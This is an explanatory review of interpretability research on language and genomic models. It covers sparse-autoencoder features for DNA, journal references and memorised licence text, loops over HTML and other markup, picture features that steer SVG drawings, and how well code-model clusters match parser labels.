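Biologists used all these terms long before Evo 2, so the features are better candidates for human concepts than A/1/2937 is. They also generalise to some extent. The coding feature found in human DNA is also active on bacterial genes, and the exon and intron features mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The mammoth is a weaker test if the training data included its close relative, the elephant.

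*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* measures the match more broadly, using annotations of the human genome. It scores features by F1, which combines specificity *p* and sensitivity *s* as 2*ps*/(*p* + *s*) and is high only if both are high. SAE features were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and in 26 of those F1 was above 0.7. A feature that is right 70% of the time and finds 70% of the cases would score 0.7, so even many of the good matches are probably loose. Training the SAE on a mix of species and on longer stretches of DNA helped it recover features of the human genome.

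#### The prophage feature under test

The prophage feature, f/19746, has had the most scrutiny. Some bacteria have CRISPR arrays, which hold short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. The feature is active on these spacers, and it remained active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled their letters. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences.

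The experiment counts against memorisation, but it also weakens the case for the feature's label, because the feature stayed active on scrambled spacers, which no longer contain a viral sequence. It was also active after the last repeat, where there are no more spacers. At least inside CRISPR arrays, then, the feature seems to respond to the position after a repeat, whatever sequence is there.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It was cleanly active on the prophages of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated regions. After they smoothed its signal, its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional detection program, scored at least 0.11 higher than both. The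 feature is therefore usable for detecting prophages, but imprecise. Some of its errors may occur because bacterial genomes contain other mobile pieces of DNA that resemble prophages.

The claims about Evo 2 have become slightly more careful. The abstract of the 2025 preprint says the model learns biological features "autonomously", whereas the peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026), describes representations "associated with" such features. The later wording fits the evidence better, because most of the evidence is about where the features are active and little is about their effect on the output. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports only early signs that steering works. The evidence is better for the simple DNA feature of 2023, whose activity and effect on the output both match its label.

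Some features in models trained on biological sequences also detect surface regularities. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from a model of proteins, which are written as strings of letters for amino acids. GPT-5 agents labelled every feature, assigning 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalysis, but also 967 to unusual mixtures of amino acids, 284 to repeats and 269 to short sequence patterns. The last three groups make up about 9% of the total. These proportions are rough because the labels are a language model's guesses.

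### What training data and vocabulary contribute

Evo 2 has features for exons, while the one-layer model has only a format feature. Training data may explain the difference, since Evo 2 trained on genomes and the one-layer model trained on the Pile. The Pile mostly contains DNA as short quotations in scientific papers, too little to learn genetics from. Evo 2 also has 32 layers instead of one, far more parameters and a different vocabulary, so comparing the two models can't separate the causes.

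The results of Lindsey and colleagues suggest that, at least for finding prophages, the choice of training data matters more than model size. ProkBERT-mini, which has 110 million parameters and was trained on a carefully chosen set of prokaryotic genomes, scored 0.658, close to the 0.680 scored by Evo 2, which has 7 billion. The weakest models were trained entirely or mostly on human DNA. This is expected for a task about bacteria, but it shows that training on a large amount of DNA does not help much if the DNA comes from the wrong organisms.

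They also tested whether training was needed. A classifier for telling viral DNA fragments from bacterial ones scored 0.979 with activations from a trained model called GENERanno and 0.418 with activations from the same network with random weights. When the researchers shuffled the letters in each fragment, preserving only their overall proportions, the scores of all the models fell to between 0 and 0.13. The trained models therefore use the order of the letters. The DNA feature in the one-layer model still lacks this kind of control.

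A model's token vocabulary affects which patterns are easy to learn. The one-layer model's tokenizer learned its tokens from general text, so it cuts DNA into pieces of varying length, and a codon (a group of three letters) may begin in one token and end in the next. A model would have to undo this splitting before it could follow a gene's codons. Evo 2 avoids the problem by reading one letter per token, while the Nucleotide Transformer reads six letters at a time, according to *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*.

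The choice of tokens also affects what researchers can recover from a model. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* compares how well DNABERT and DNABERT-2, which split DNA into tokens differently, find the places where yeast begins to copy its DNA. Both models could do the task, but the tokens influenced how each one represented patterns that depend on order, and how easy those patterns were to interpret. Goodfire suspects that Evo 2's small vocabulary also explains why its clearest features were in such a late layer. With few possible tokens to predict, the model may need only a few layers to turn a detected pattern into a prediction.

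A large general-purpose language model could still have features for exons, since it will have been trained on far more genetics text than a one-layer model could learn. But that text probably describes exons in words much more often than it shows their DNA sequences.

### A feature for PLOS ONE references

The one-layer model also has a very narrow feature for journal abbreviations in scientific papers. A/1/3949 is active on the token "pone", which stands for the journal PLOS ONE in references such as @pone.0082392. It is occasionally active on "pgen" and "pcbi", the abbreviations for two sister journals. It predicts the full stop that follows.

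The feature is active on 0.02% of tokens, and Arabic script makes up only about six times as much of the training data. Some of the feature's activity is not clearly about PLOS, so Bricken and colleagues conclude more cautiously that at least one token in 10,000 is such an abbreviation, which is at least 10 million of the 100 billion training tokens. The @ sign suggests that the abbreviations come from programs that convert articles to plain text, some of which insert a key of this form wherever the article cites a source. One article could then contribute dozens. The researchers noticed how much scientific text the Pile contains because of this feature, though they had not set out to count journal references.

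The "pone" feature also shows how logit weights can mislead. The matching feature in the second model, B/1/3321, is active on almost exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, yet the correlation between the two features' logit weights is negative, as if they had opposite effects. The full stop is the only token that both features raise strongly. The other weights are mostly noise, which differs between the models. This noise has little effect on predictions because other parts of the network have already made those tokens unlikely after "pone", but a correlation over the whole vocabulary includes all of them.

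The PLOS ONE feature has only been shown to link the journal's abbreviation, or occasionally a sister journal's, to one punctuation mark. No evidence connects it with the journal's full name, its subject matter or scientific journals in general. So although scientists have a name for PLOS ONE, the evidence doesn't show that the feature matches their concept of the journal.

### How a chain of features reproduces licence text

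Some features respond to slightly longer sequences. A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", which requires the model to use both "COVID" and the hyphen. In A/4, a larger dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a series of features that seem to reproduce part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Many software licences include this standard legal language to avoid guaranteeing that the product works.

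If we treat each word as one token, the chain works roughly like this:

1. On "FITNESS" in this phrase, a feature becomes active and raises the score of "FOR".
2. When "FOR" appears, another feature becomes active and raises "A".
3. On "A", a further feature raises "PARTICULAR", and on "PARTICULAR" yet another raises "PURPOSE".

Each feature has to respond to more than the current word. Many words can follow "A" in capitals, but "PARTICULAR" is nearly certain only in this phrase. The attention block supplies information about the earlier words, and the neurons respond to the combination of that information and the current word. Each feature affects the next only through the word the model writes, not through a direct connection.

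This is memorisation, because the model stores the wording itself rather than a rule that would produce it. Memorising the text greatly reduces the model's prediction loss. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 95%, the loss is about 0.07 bits per word, compared with 6 bits for three random letters of DNA. The chain also fits an earlier theory by some of the same researchers. They had trained small networks on many repetitions of a limited set of examples, and found that the networks stored the individual examples in superposition instead of learning general features. The licence features look similar, since each is nearly binary and responds to one very specific situation. Finding anything so specific in 512 neurons is surprising, and Bricken and colleagues expect such mechanisms to be noisy.

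The lowercase "or" with no comma before it points to the notice of the GNU General Public License as the source, since the common MIT and BSD licences word the passage differently. Programmers paste the GNU notice at the top of each file, so a project with a thousand files can contain a thousand copies. Lawyers would recognise the legal concept, the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, in a sentence such as "we do not promise that this software will suit your needs", but the study gives no reason to think that the chain would respond to that sentence.

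#### Memorised text in larger models

Later work supports the idea that repetition produced the chain. *ParaPO* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, reports that language models more readily memorise sequences they encounter often, and that larger models memorise more. A licence is easy to memorise because it appears so often in the training data. Repetition isn't the only cause of memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the most memorised training texts were those with the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. A small model trained mostly on English can't predict a line of Japanese from general patterns, so if it predicts the line well, it has probably memorised it.

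*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) presents evidence that SAEs themselves memorise the most common short sequences in their training data. The more often a sequence appeared, the more accurately the SAE rebuilt its activations and the fewer features it used. An SAE might therefore have a separate feature for each step of a licence phrase partly because the phrase was so common in its training data. The language model has still memorised the phrase, since the next-word predictions come from the model, but the SAE may divide that memory into neater steps than the model uses.

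Experiments that prevent memorisation give another way to examine the chain. Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. The model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so a chain like the one for licence text would have gaps. *Apertus* (2025) describes a test in which the developers added passages from Project Gutenberg books to the training data, repeating some more often than others. Neither model reproduced the passages more closely than the baseline, however often they appeared in the training data.

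The developers think Goldfish loss keeps the model from tying a whole memorised passage to its opening tokens, which is somewhat different from breaking a chain. They cite earlier work in which models recalled a memorised passage best when its opening came at the very start of the input. A chain in which each feature depends only on the last few words should work equally well anywhere in the input, so larger models probably recall long passages with something more than the short links found in the one-layer model.

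## How do features follow HTML, Markdown and other markup?

Markup is text that gives instructions about structure or layout, such as the tags in a web page or the hyphens that start list items. Its symbols appear in a fairly fixed order. The one-layer model of 2023 has features that track this order. They work like the licence-text chain but form loops. In larger models, some features also respond to what the markup represents, such as an item's place in a list or an eye in a drawing.

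### Loops through the text

In a loop, a feature is active on the current token and makes certain next tokens more likely. The model writes one of them, that token activates another feature, and eventually the first feature is active again. Bricken and colleagues compare these loops to finite state automata, which are idealised machines that move between a limited number of states one symbol at a time. The smallest loop contains only the base64 feature A/0/45, which promotes tokens that activate it again.

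Two features are enough to produce names like `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`, a style that programmers often use for values that never change:

1. The word "ARRAY" activates A/0/207, a feature for text in capitals, which makes an underscore more likely.
2. The underscore activates A/0/358, which makes more text in capitals likely.
3. The model writes "MAX", and A/0/207 is active again.

These two steps don't determine where the name ends. If the model gives the underscore a probability of 2/3 after every word, names will have 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 words on average, but one in three will have a single word and a few will have ten or more. To end a name sensibly, the model needs other information, such as the names that appear earlier in the file.

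Similar loops occur in writing systems whose characters the tokenizer splits. It splits the Tamil letter ண into two tokens, where the first roughly identifies the alphabet and the second identifies the letter. One feature is active on the first tokens of characters and another on the second tokens, so the two features alternate.

Chinese is more complicated, because common characters have their own tokens and rarer ones are split. One feature is active on the first part of a split character and predicts the rest. The other is active on whole characters and on the last parts of split ones. Readers of Chinese have no word for this second group of tokens, which the feature groups together because the same tokens can follow any of them.

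#### The HTML loop

HTML marks the parts of a web page with tags in angle brackets. For example, `<div>` opens a block of the page and `<span>` opens a stretch of text. Bricken and colleagues describe a system of four features that could produce `<div>`, a newline, two tabs and `<span>`. The main path is a cycle:

| Current token | What becomes likely next |
|---|---|
| `<` | A tag name, such as "div" |
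| A tag name | `>` |
| `>` | A newline and tabs |
| A newline and tabs | `<` |

A/0/20 is active on the opening bracket, and A/0/0 handles the step after the tag name.

The cycle leaves out attributes, which are extra information inside a tag, such as the address in the link `<a href="page.html">`. After "href", the model has to write an equals sign, a quotation mark, an address and another quotation mark before it can close the tag. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that A/0/0 can lead to "href" and that their four features don't describe what happens next. They chose the smallest dictionary because the system is simple there, and they expect the system in A/1 to be much more complex.

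The cycle also doesn't record which tags are open. A `<span>` that opens inside a `<div>` has to close before the `<div>` does, and no system with a fixed number of states can enforce this rule for tags nested to any depth. The model may still get many cases right, because its attention block can attend to earlier tags.

#### Why these loops are not learned circuits

In interpretability research, a circuit is usually a set of features connected through the model's weights, so that the activity of one directly changes the activity of another. The features in these loops, like those in the licence-text chain, affect each other only through the text. In a one-layer model, the attention block comes before the neurons, so what the neurons compute on one token can affect the neurons on a later token only by changing which token the model writes.

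Bricken and colleagues add that the model never learned to use these features together. In training, the next token always comes from the document, whatever the model predicted, so A/0/207 is rewarded for predicting underscores and A/0/358 for predicting capitals, but neither is rewarded for what the other does afterwards. The two features alternate because underscores and capitals alternate in real code.

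Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes the text itself and the reward depends on what it wrote. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues speculated that features in other models trained this way might adapt to one another through the text. This idea is more relevant to current chat models, which go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

The loops are a plausible interpretation of which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it promotes, not an experimental result. Bricken and colleagues offer the HTML string as an example of what the system might generate, not as recorded output. A more direct test would be to set A/0/358 to zero while the model writes names in capitals. If the loop works as described, the model should often make mistakes just after an underscore.

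### One symbol in several contexts

The same model has a separate loop for IRC, an old text chat system. Bricken and colleagues give the example `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`, where the angle brackets enclose a username. From such features they correctly guessed that the Pile contains many chats about Linux.

An opening bracket predicts a tag name in HTML and a username in IRC, so the model has to combine the bracket with its context to predict the next token well. The feature A/0/20 is a token-in-context feature because it is active on the opening bracket specifically in HTML, whereas a context feature would be active throughout the HTML.

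The neurons detect such combinations with help from the attention block. Attention alone is less suited to this because a single head mostly relates two tokens at a time, and recognising HTML may require relating several.

Similarly, writers using LaTeX, the markup language of many scientific papers, put a dollar sign before and after a formula within a sentence, while in ordinary text the sign refers to money. Smith, whose earlier work Bricken and colleagues credit, trained an SAE on one layer of neurons in a six-layer model and found a feature for the dollar sign in LaTeX equations.

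It would be useful to know whether Smith's feature distinguishes the opening sign from the closing one. Mathematics follows the first and prose usually follows the second, so a feature that responds the same way to both could detect LaTeX but would help little in predicting the next token.

Ordinary punctuation shows the same pattern. Besides the apostrophe feature that predicts "s", Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds to the apostrophe in words like "we'll" and "they'll", and another that responds to it in words like "don't" and "won't". The word before the apostrophe largely determines which letters follow, so separate features allow a more precise prediction. They also found a feature that is active only on newline characters.

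Feature splitting produces many more features of this type by replacing broad features for a token or a context with features for particular combinations of the two. A/4 has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, though researchers disagree about whether the model itself represents so many combinations separately.

These features are often easier to understand from the tokens they promote than from the tokens that activate them. A/0/341 activates most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing, but also on "this" and on adjectives such as "special". A mathematical noun is likely to follow each of these words, and the feature promotes words such as "denominator".

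A/0/20 may work in the same way, by signalling that a tag name comes next. If so, it should also be active on the `</` of a closing tag, since a tag name follows that too. It should be much less active on a `<` that means "less than", even in a script inside a web page.

### HTML features in other models

Features for HTML are common in other language models, at least according to their labels. Neuronpedia lists one for "HTML document structure and markup elements" in Pythia-70M, a very small model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, and another for closing tags and attributes in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A feature in layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B is labeled "HTML tagging syntax and structural elements".

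These labels are too broad to show whether a feature responds to angle brackets, tag names or everything inside a tag, but they make it unlikely that HTML features are specific to one model design or one set of training data.

A feature from Gemma Scope offers slightly more evidence. Neuronpedia gives it three labels, including "HTML tag delimiters", and reports that it is active on 0.094% of tokens. Three of the ten tokens it promotes most are `)}>`, `}}">` and `'}}>`. Programmers use such sequences to end an attribute and close the tag in templates that mix HTML with code. The feature may therefore cover part of what the four-feature loop left out.

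The other seven tokens are archaic, such as "myself" and "himself" spelled with the long s of old books, and the old French "étoient". They have nothing to do with HTML, but as with the base64 feature in Gemma 3, the logit weights may not show what the feature promotes.

Another feature in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "HTML" rather than to tags. Neuronpedia shows two labels for it, and one adds that the word appears particularly in reference to coding and websites. That describes where people usually write "HTML", but the feature cannot detect whether the text is about websites. Its SAE reads the input to the first layer, before attention has moved any information between tokens, so the feature can depend only on the current token and its position.

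### Lists and Markdown

The loops in the one-layer model do not represent how many times they have repeated. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, Templeton and colleagues found features that are active at particular positions in a list, regardless of what the items there contain.

None of these features is active on the first line of a list. Templeton and colleagues think this is because the model does not interpret the text as a list until the second line. The model processes text from left to right, so if the first line of a shopping list is "eggs", its activations there cannot depend on the items below that show it is a list.

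An item's position in a list, which people describe with words like "second" and "third", is a more abstract property than the hyphen or number that introduces the item. Templeton and colleagues found features for list position by manual inspection and present them as a sample of what the dictionaries contain, but report no measurements of specificity or sensitivity. In a numbered list, a feature for the third item could be responding to the number 3. The evidence would be more convincing if the same feature were active on the third item of a bulleted list and inactive on a "3" elsewhere.

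Chat models write many of their lists in Markdown, a markup language that uses ordinary characters. A hash at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen or asterisk makes a bullet, and vertical bars divide the cells of a table. These characters have other uses too, such as in Python, where a hash starts a comment and an asterisk multiplies two numbers.

A model that writes both Markdown and Python would benefit from separate features for the hash that marks a heading and the hash that starts a comment, just as the one-layer model benefits from recognising an angle bracket in HTML. The list-position features represent an item's place in the list rather than the character that introduces it, so they are not evidence of such separate features.

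Tables would also need more than a loop. Each row normally has the same number of cells as the header row, so a model has to keep track of which column it is in. A feature for column position would be the counterpart of the list-position features, and one could test it the same way, by changing the cells' contents while keeping the layout.

### From markup to the picture it draws

SVG is a markup language for pictures. Each tag draws a shape, and its attributes give the shape's position, size and colour. ASCII art makes pictures out of ordinary characters, such as an @ for each eye. A model could write valid SVG tags or plausible rows of characters without representing what the pictures show.

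Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025) looked for features that respond to the subject of a picture. They asked Claude to draw smiley faces in SVG and in ASCII art, and removed every comment or description that could identify the face or its parts. They then used an SAE trained on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which features were active.

One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings, and also on descriptions of eyes in several languages. As text, the two eyes have almost nothing in common, since an SVG eye is a `<circle>` tag with three or more numbers and an ASCII eye is a single @. The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears, cats and dogs, in models ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

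#### How the feature depends on context

An @ alone does not activate the eye feature. In the ASCII face, the feature became active only after the model had read an underscore for the top of the head, slashes for the forehead and the two @ signs. In SVG, it needed an earlier circle for the outline of the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the feature was no longer active on them. As with the first item of a list, the model had not yet read the text that would identify the circles as eyes.

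Anthropic also tested a drawing of a dog on the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its training as a chat assistant. Features for body parts were most active in the correct places, and those for eyes, mouth and nose were also active on the ASCII face. But the eye feature also responded to the dog's ears and nose. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle.

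The mistake may come from the shape, since a red rounded rectangle could well be a mouth in another drawing. It may also come from the order of the code, if the model has learned that a mouth usually follows the eyes. A person's drawing of a dog gives some support to the second explanation. No nose feature was active when the nose came before the eyes in the code, but one became active when the researchers moved the nose after them.

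One could separate the two explanations by keeping the tags in the same order and changing only the coordinates. If the eye feature stayed equally active when the two small circles were outside the head, it would depend more on the order in which shapes are usually drawn than on their geometry.

The published account is unclear about how much the attributes matter. It describes the eye feature in Haiku as sensitive to the colours of the circles and the size of the whole image, but later describes the features in both models as quite resilient to changes in colour and radius. Both could be true if such changes weaken a feature without turning it off, but the account gives no measurements to settle this.

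#### Steering a drawing

The steering experiment tested whether these features also affect what the model draws. The researchers gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a simple yellow smiley, with no comments or labels, and asked for another SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model produced almost the same face, with the smile slightly lower.

The researchers then steered the model with features they had found in ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. Many were what they call motor features, which promote the word for a concept, whereas perceptual features respond to text about it. Setting a "say smile" feature to a negative value produced a frown in both SVG and the ASCII face. A weaker setting produced a straight mouth. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles, while the drawings kept the bold colours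 and round shapes of the original.

The mouth's expression depends on the coordinates in its code, so changing it takes more than a change of vocabulary. The original smile is the curve `M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60`, which starts at (30, 60), ends at (70, 60) and bends towards (50, 80). In SVG, y-coordinates increase down the image. The middle of the curve is at y = ¼ × 60 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 60 = 70, which is below the two ends, so the mouth smiles. Replacing 80 with 60 makes the mouth straight, and replacing it with 40 makes it frown.

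Changing a single number is therefore enough to turn the smile into a frown, and the word "smile" need not appear in the code. A feature that only promoted the word could not do this. The model's later layers must convert the feature's effect into different coordinates, but the researchers did not investigate how.

This is good evidence that some features connect markup with its meaning, particularly because the researchers chose the steering features from prose and then tested them on code. It doesn't show how common or reliable such features are. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and the study covers only a few drawings of familiar objects and gives no success rates for steering. Only some of the features worked for steering, and motor features worked better than perceptual ones, so the feature that recognises a circle as an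 eye may not work well for making the model draw an eye.

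## Do features match the parts of a program that programmers name?

A parser, a standard programming tool, automatically labels every part of a program and arranges the parts in an abstract syntax tree (AST). For the line `total = add(2, 3)`, the top of the tree is an assignment. Below it are the identifier `total` and a function call, and below the call are the function's name, `add`, and the arguments 2 and 3. Programmers use most of these terms themselves. Researchers can compare what a model represents with the parser's labels, instead of relying on a rough proxy as they had to for base64.

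Much of the evidence comes from single neurons or groups of similar tokens, not from SAE features. It suggests that models represent many named parts of programs, but the results differ a lot between models. It is also often hard to tell whether a model represents a construct or just the keyword that introduces it.

### Cells and neurons for code

Researchers were looking for such units before today's language models existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained small recurrent networks to predict text one character at a time, some on *War and Peace* and others on about 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code. These networks carry a memory from each character to the next, stored as numbers called cells.

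Several cells were easy to interpret. One type was active inside strings or comments, another inside the parentheses after `if`, and another became more active as indentation increased. These three presumably come from the Linux networks, since the novel contains no code. Another cell was active inside quotation marks, and one became gradually less active from the start of each line.

The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although the training method could only learn directly from dependencies of up to 100 characters. The researchers suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. However, the evidence is a few examples, and they did not measure specificity or sensitivity.

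As with semicolons, a feature can match a programmer's term without representing what the term means. In the C code of the Linux kernel, a cell that switches on at `/*` and off at `*/` would match many comments perfectly. It would need memory, but no representation of what a comment is for.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found more specialised neurons in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect over 100 properties of text, including its programming language, and limited each classifier to a few neurons, or even one.

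One neuron in the billion-parameter model is active on the word `return` in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting such neurons to zero made predictions worse in the contexts where they are active and had little effect elsewhere. Many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments, so "text in a Go file" is not quite the right label. Their inactivity there makes sense if they help predict syntax, because comments are mostly English.

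Another neuron shows how a label can pass a test and still be too narrow. It identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet fewer than half of the tokens that activated it were in titles, and the rest were in section headings. The test compared titles with randomly chosen text, which contains few headings, so the neuron's responses to headings barely lowered its score. A test of a neuron for function calls could fail in the same way if the comparison text contained few function definitions, which also have a name followed by parentheses.

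### Clusters and the parser's labels

For a broader comparison, researchers can start with the model's own groupings and check whether the parser has names for them. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) does this mainly with CodeBERT, a 2020 model. CodeBERT was trained partly to fill in hidden tokens, so it reads a whole piece of code at once, including the part after each token.

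The researchers ran programs from CodeNet, a public collection, through the model and recorded the activations for every token. They then used K-means to sort the tokens into 350 clusters, grouping tokens with similar activations together. They compared these clusters with labels from Tree-sitter, a parser that handles many programming languages.

Clusters differ from features because k-means puts each token in exactly one cluster, while an SAE can describe the same token with several features at once. For example, the `i` in a loop might activate one feature for identifiers, another for loops and another for the letter itself. So even if the clusters don't match the parser's labels, an SAE trained on the same model might have features that do.

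#### What alignment and coverage measure

Let *C*ₑ be the set of tokens in a cluster and *C*ₕ the set of tokens with a particular parser label. The cluster aligns if at least a fraction θ of its tokens have the same label:

$$\alpha_\theta(C_e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \ge \theta \text{ for some } C_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coverage asks whether at least one cluster aligns with a given label:

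$$\kappa_\theta(C_h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \ge \theta \text{ for some } C_e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With θ at 90%, 328 of CodeBERT's 350 clusters align, or 94%, but they cover only 36 of the 72 labels, or 50%. Sharma and colleagues report an overall score of 0.719, which equals the average of these two percentages and hides the difference between them.

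Alignment can be high even when coverage is very low. If all 350 clusters contained only variable names, every cluster would align with the label "identifier", and coverage would be one label in 72. CodeBERT's coverage is much higher, at 36 labels, but half of the labels still have no aligned cluster. The 328 clusters that do align average about nine per covered label.

Even the 50% is generous, because both formulas divide by the size of the cluster and so measure something like specificity. Measuring sensitivity would require dividing by |*C*ₕ|, the number of tokens with the label. Without that, a cluster of 20 numbers is enough to cover the label for numbers, even if thousands of other numbers are scattered across the remaining clusters.

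#### Clusters that align because of spelling

A cluster can also align with a label that has nothing to do with why its members are grouped together. One cluster in the study contains variable names that end in "1", such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. The cluster should align perfectly because all of them are identifiers, but they are grouped by their final character.

Such clusters are common. In about 31% of CodeBERT's clusters, at least 80% of the tokens share a suffix, and in about 33% they share a prefix. The two groups may overlap, and some shared endings come from how the tokenizer splits words. Still, much of the alignment may come from format detectors that happen to fall inside a broad syntactic category.

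Other clusters are harder to explain by spelling because their members look quite different. One contains `public`, `private` and `protected`, which programmers call access modifiers. They control how other code can access part of a program. Another cluster contains symbols such as `<`, `==` and `!=`, which programmers call comparison operators.

The clusters can also separate uses of the same symbol. Depending on context, `<` may compare two numbers, enclose a type in Java or be part of the `<?` that opens a block of PHP, and its cluster can show which use the model has detected. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the clusters help people understand a model that identifies programming languages. Three annotators judged that the most important token explained the prediction by itself in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token was not enough but its cluster helped.

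#### The effect of dropping common tokens

Before clustering, the researchers removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because they tend to form large, uninformative clusters. They also discarded very large clusters. This filtering is reasonable because it makes the remaining clusters easier to examine, but it affects both scores.

Removing the most common punctuation and keywords makes alignment easier, because identifiers then make up a larger share of the remaining tokens. If identifiers made up 95% of the tokens, most random groups would pass the 90% threshold. A comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the 94% to expect by chance.

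Removing tokens probably lowers coverage, because Tree-sitter gives many symbols and keywords their own labels, and a label cannot have a cluster if its only token has been removed. If the list of 72 still includes such labels, some of the missing half is due to how the data was prepared rather than to the model. The study also cannot show whether CodeBERT separates the different roles of a common symbol, such as the semicolons that end statements and those inside the header of a `for` loop in C.

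#### Results for other models and after further training

The same analysis gives very different results for UniXCoder, a related model, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a newer model that predicts text from left to right:

| Model | Clusters aligned at 90% (of 350) | Labels covered |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 36 (50%) |
| UniXCoder | 96 | 5 (7%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 | 20 (28%) |
| CodeBERT, further trained to predict syntax labels | 341 | 55 (76%) |
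| CodeBERT, further trained to detect compile errors | 306 | 25 (35%) |
| CodeBERT, further trained to identify programming languages | 295 | 21 (13%) |

UniXCoder's low figure makes it less likely that chance alone explains CodeBERT's score, because a mix of tokens that made random clusters align should have raised both scores. But it also means the CodeBERT result does not generalise. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, since alignment tends to be highest in early and middle layers and to fall in later ones, most sharply in UniXCoder. DeepSeek-Coder is the most relevant of the three to current language models, and its clusters cover little more than a quarter of the labels.

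Further training to predict syntax labels improves the match, as expected, since the training task uses the same kind of labels as the test. Training to identify programming languages increases the number of unaligned clusters from 22 to 55. The study's text mentions a fall to two or three, but its results table contradicts this. Coverage falls to 13%, partly because it is counted against a list of about 165 labels combined from six programming languages.

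Sharma and colleagues also rewrote the programs without changing what they do, and clustered the tokens again. They measured the similarity of matching clusters by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.68 after renaming identifiers and 0.53 after reordering statements, where 1 would mean no change. The researchers describe the clusters as robust, but that depends on how much the clusters would have changed anyway, since K-means can give different clusters from different starting points. Clustering the unchanged programs a second time would measure this.

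#### Clusters without a name

The researchers also looked for labels that describe what tokens do, such as "mathematical operations" for `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. Computer science students first labelled 500 clusters by hand, and language models then did the labelling. The researchers combined similar labels into a list of 43. The role of 21 clusters was still unclear. This count is separate from the 22 clusters that failed to align with the parser, because the two counts use different labels.

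More than 21 clusters probably match no human concept, because a language model asked to describe a list of tokens will usually produce some description, and the labels were partly designed to fit the clusters. Some other clusters mixed control flow, error handling and identifiers. Sharma and colleagues think these may represent combinations of concepts, but K-means could also have produced them by forcing unrelated tokens together.

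*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and applied it to English news. At the same 90% threshold, only 30% of BERT's 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, 50% of the same clusters matched one.

The two studies are weak evidence that models organise code by grammar much more than they do English, because they used different clustering methods and filtered out different tokens. The score also depends strongly on how broad the labels are, as the jump from 30% to 50% shows, and "identifier" is a very broad label. BERT's clusters were often more specific than grammatical categories, separating baseball players from soccer players, for instance. Annotators found 243 of 279 clusters meaningful, so a cluster that does not match a grammatical label can easily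 match some other human concept.

### Telling a construct from its keyword

The word `for` appears in loops, but also in comments and in text that a program prints. A feature that represents the loop should distinguish these cases. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) tested this for 58 parts of Python and 57 parts of Rust, a language with stricter syntax. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, both trained for programming.

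The method compares two sets of neurons:

1. Write many short programs that contain a real `for` loop but vary in other ways. *A* is the set of neurons that are active on all of them.
2. Write other programs in which "for" appears only in strings, comments or the names of variables. *B* is the set of neurons that are active on all of those.
3. Remove the neurons in *B* from *A*. The ones that remain respond to the loop but not to the bare keyword.

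The concept fraction is the share of *A* that remains after removing *B*, or |*A* \ *B*| / |*A*|. For Python, it averaged 0.074 in Qwen and 0.097 in DeepSeek. At these averages, if 1,000 neurons were active on a Python construct, more than 900 would also be active when the keyword appeared elsewhere. These shared neurons need not represent the keyword, since some may be active on almost any code.

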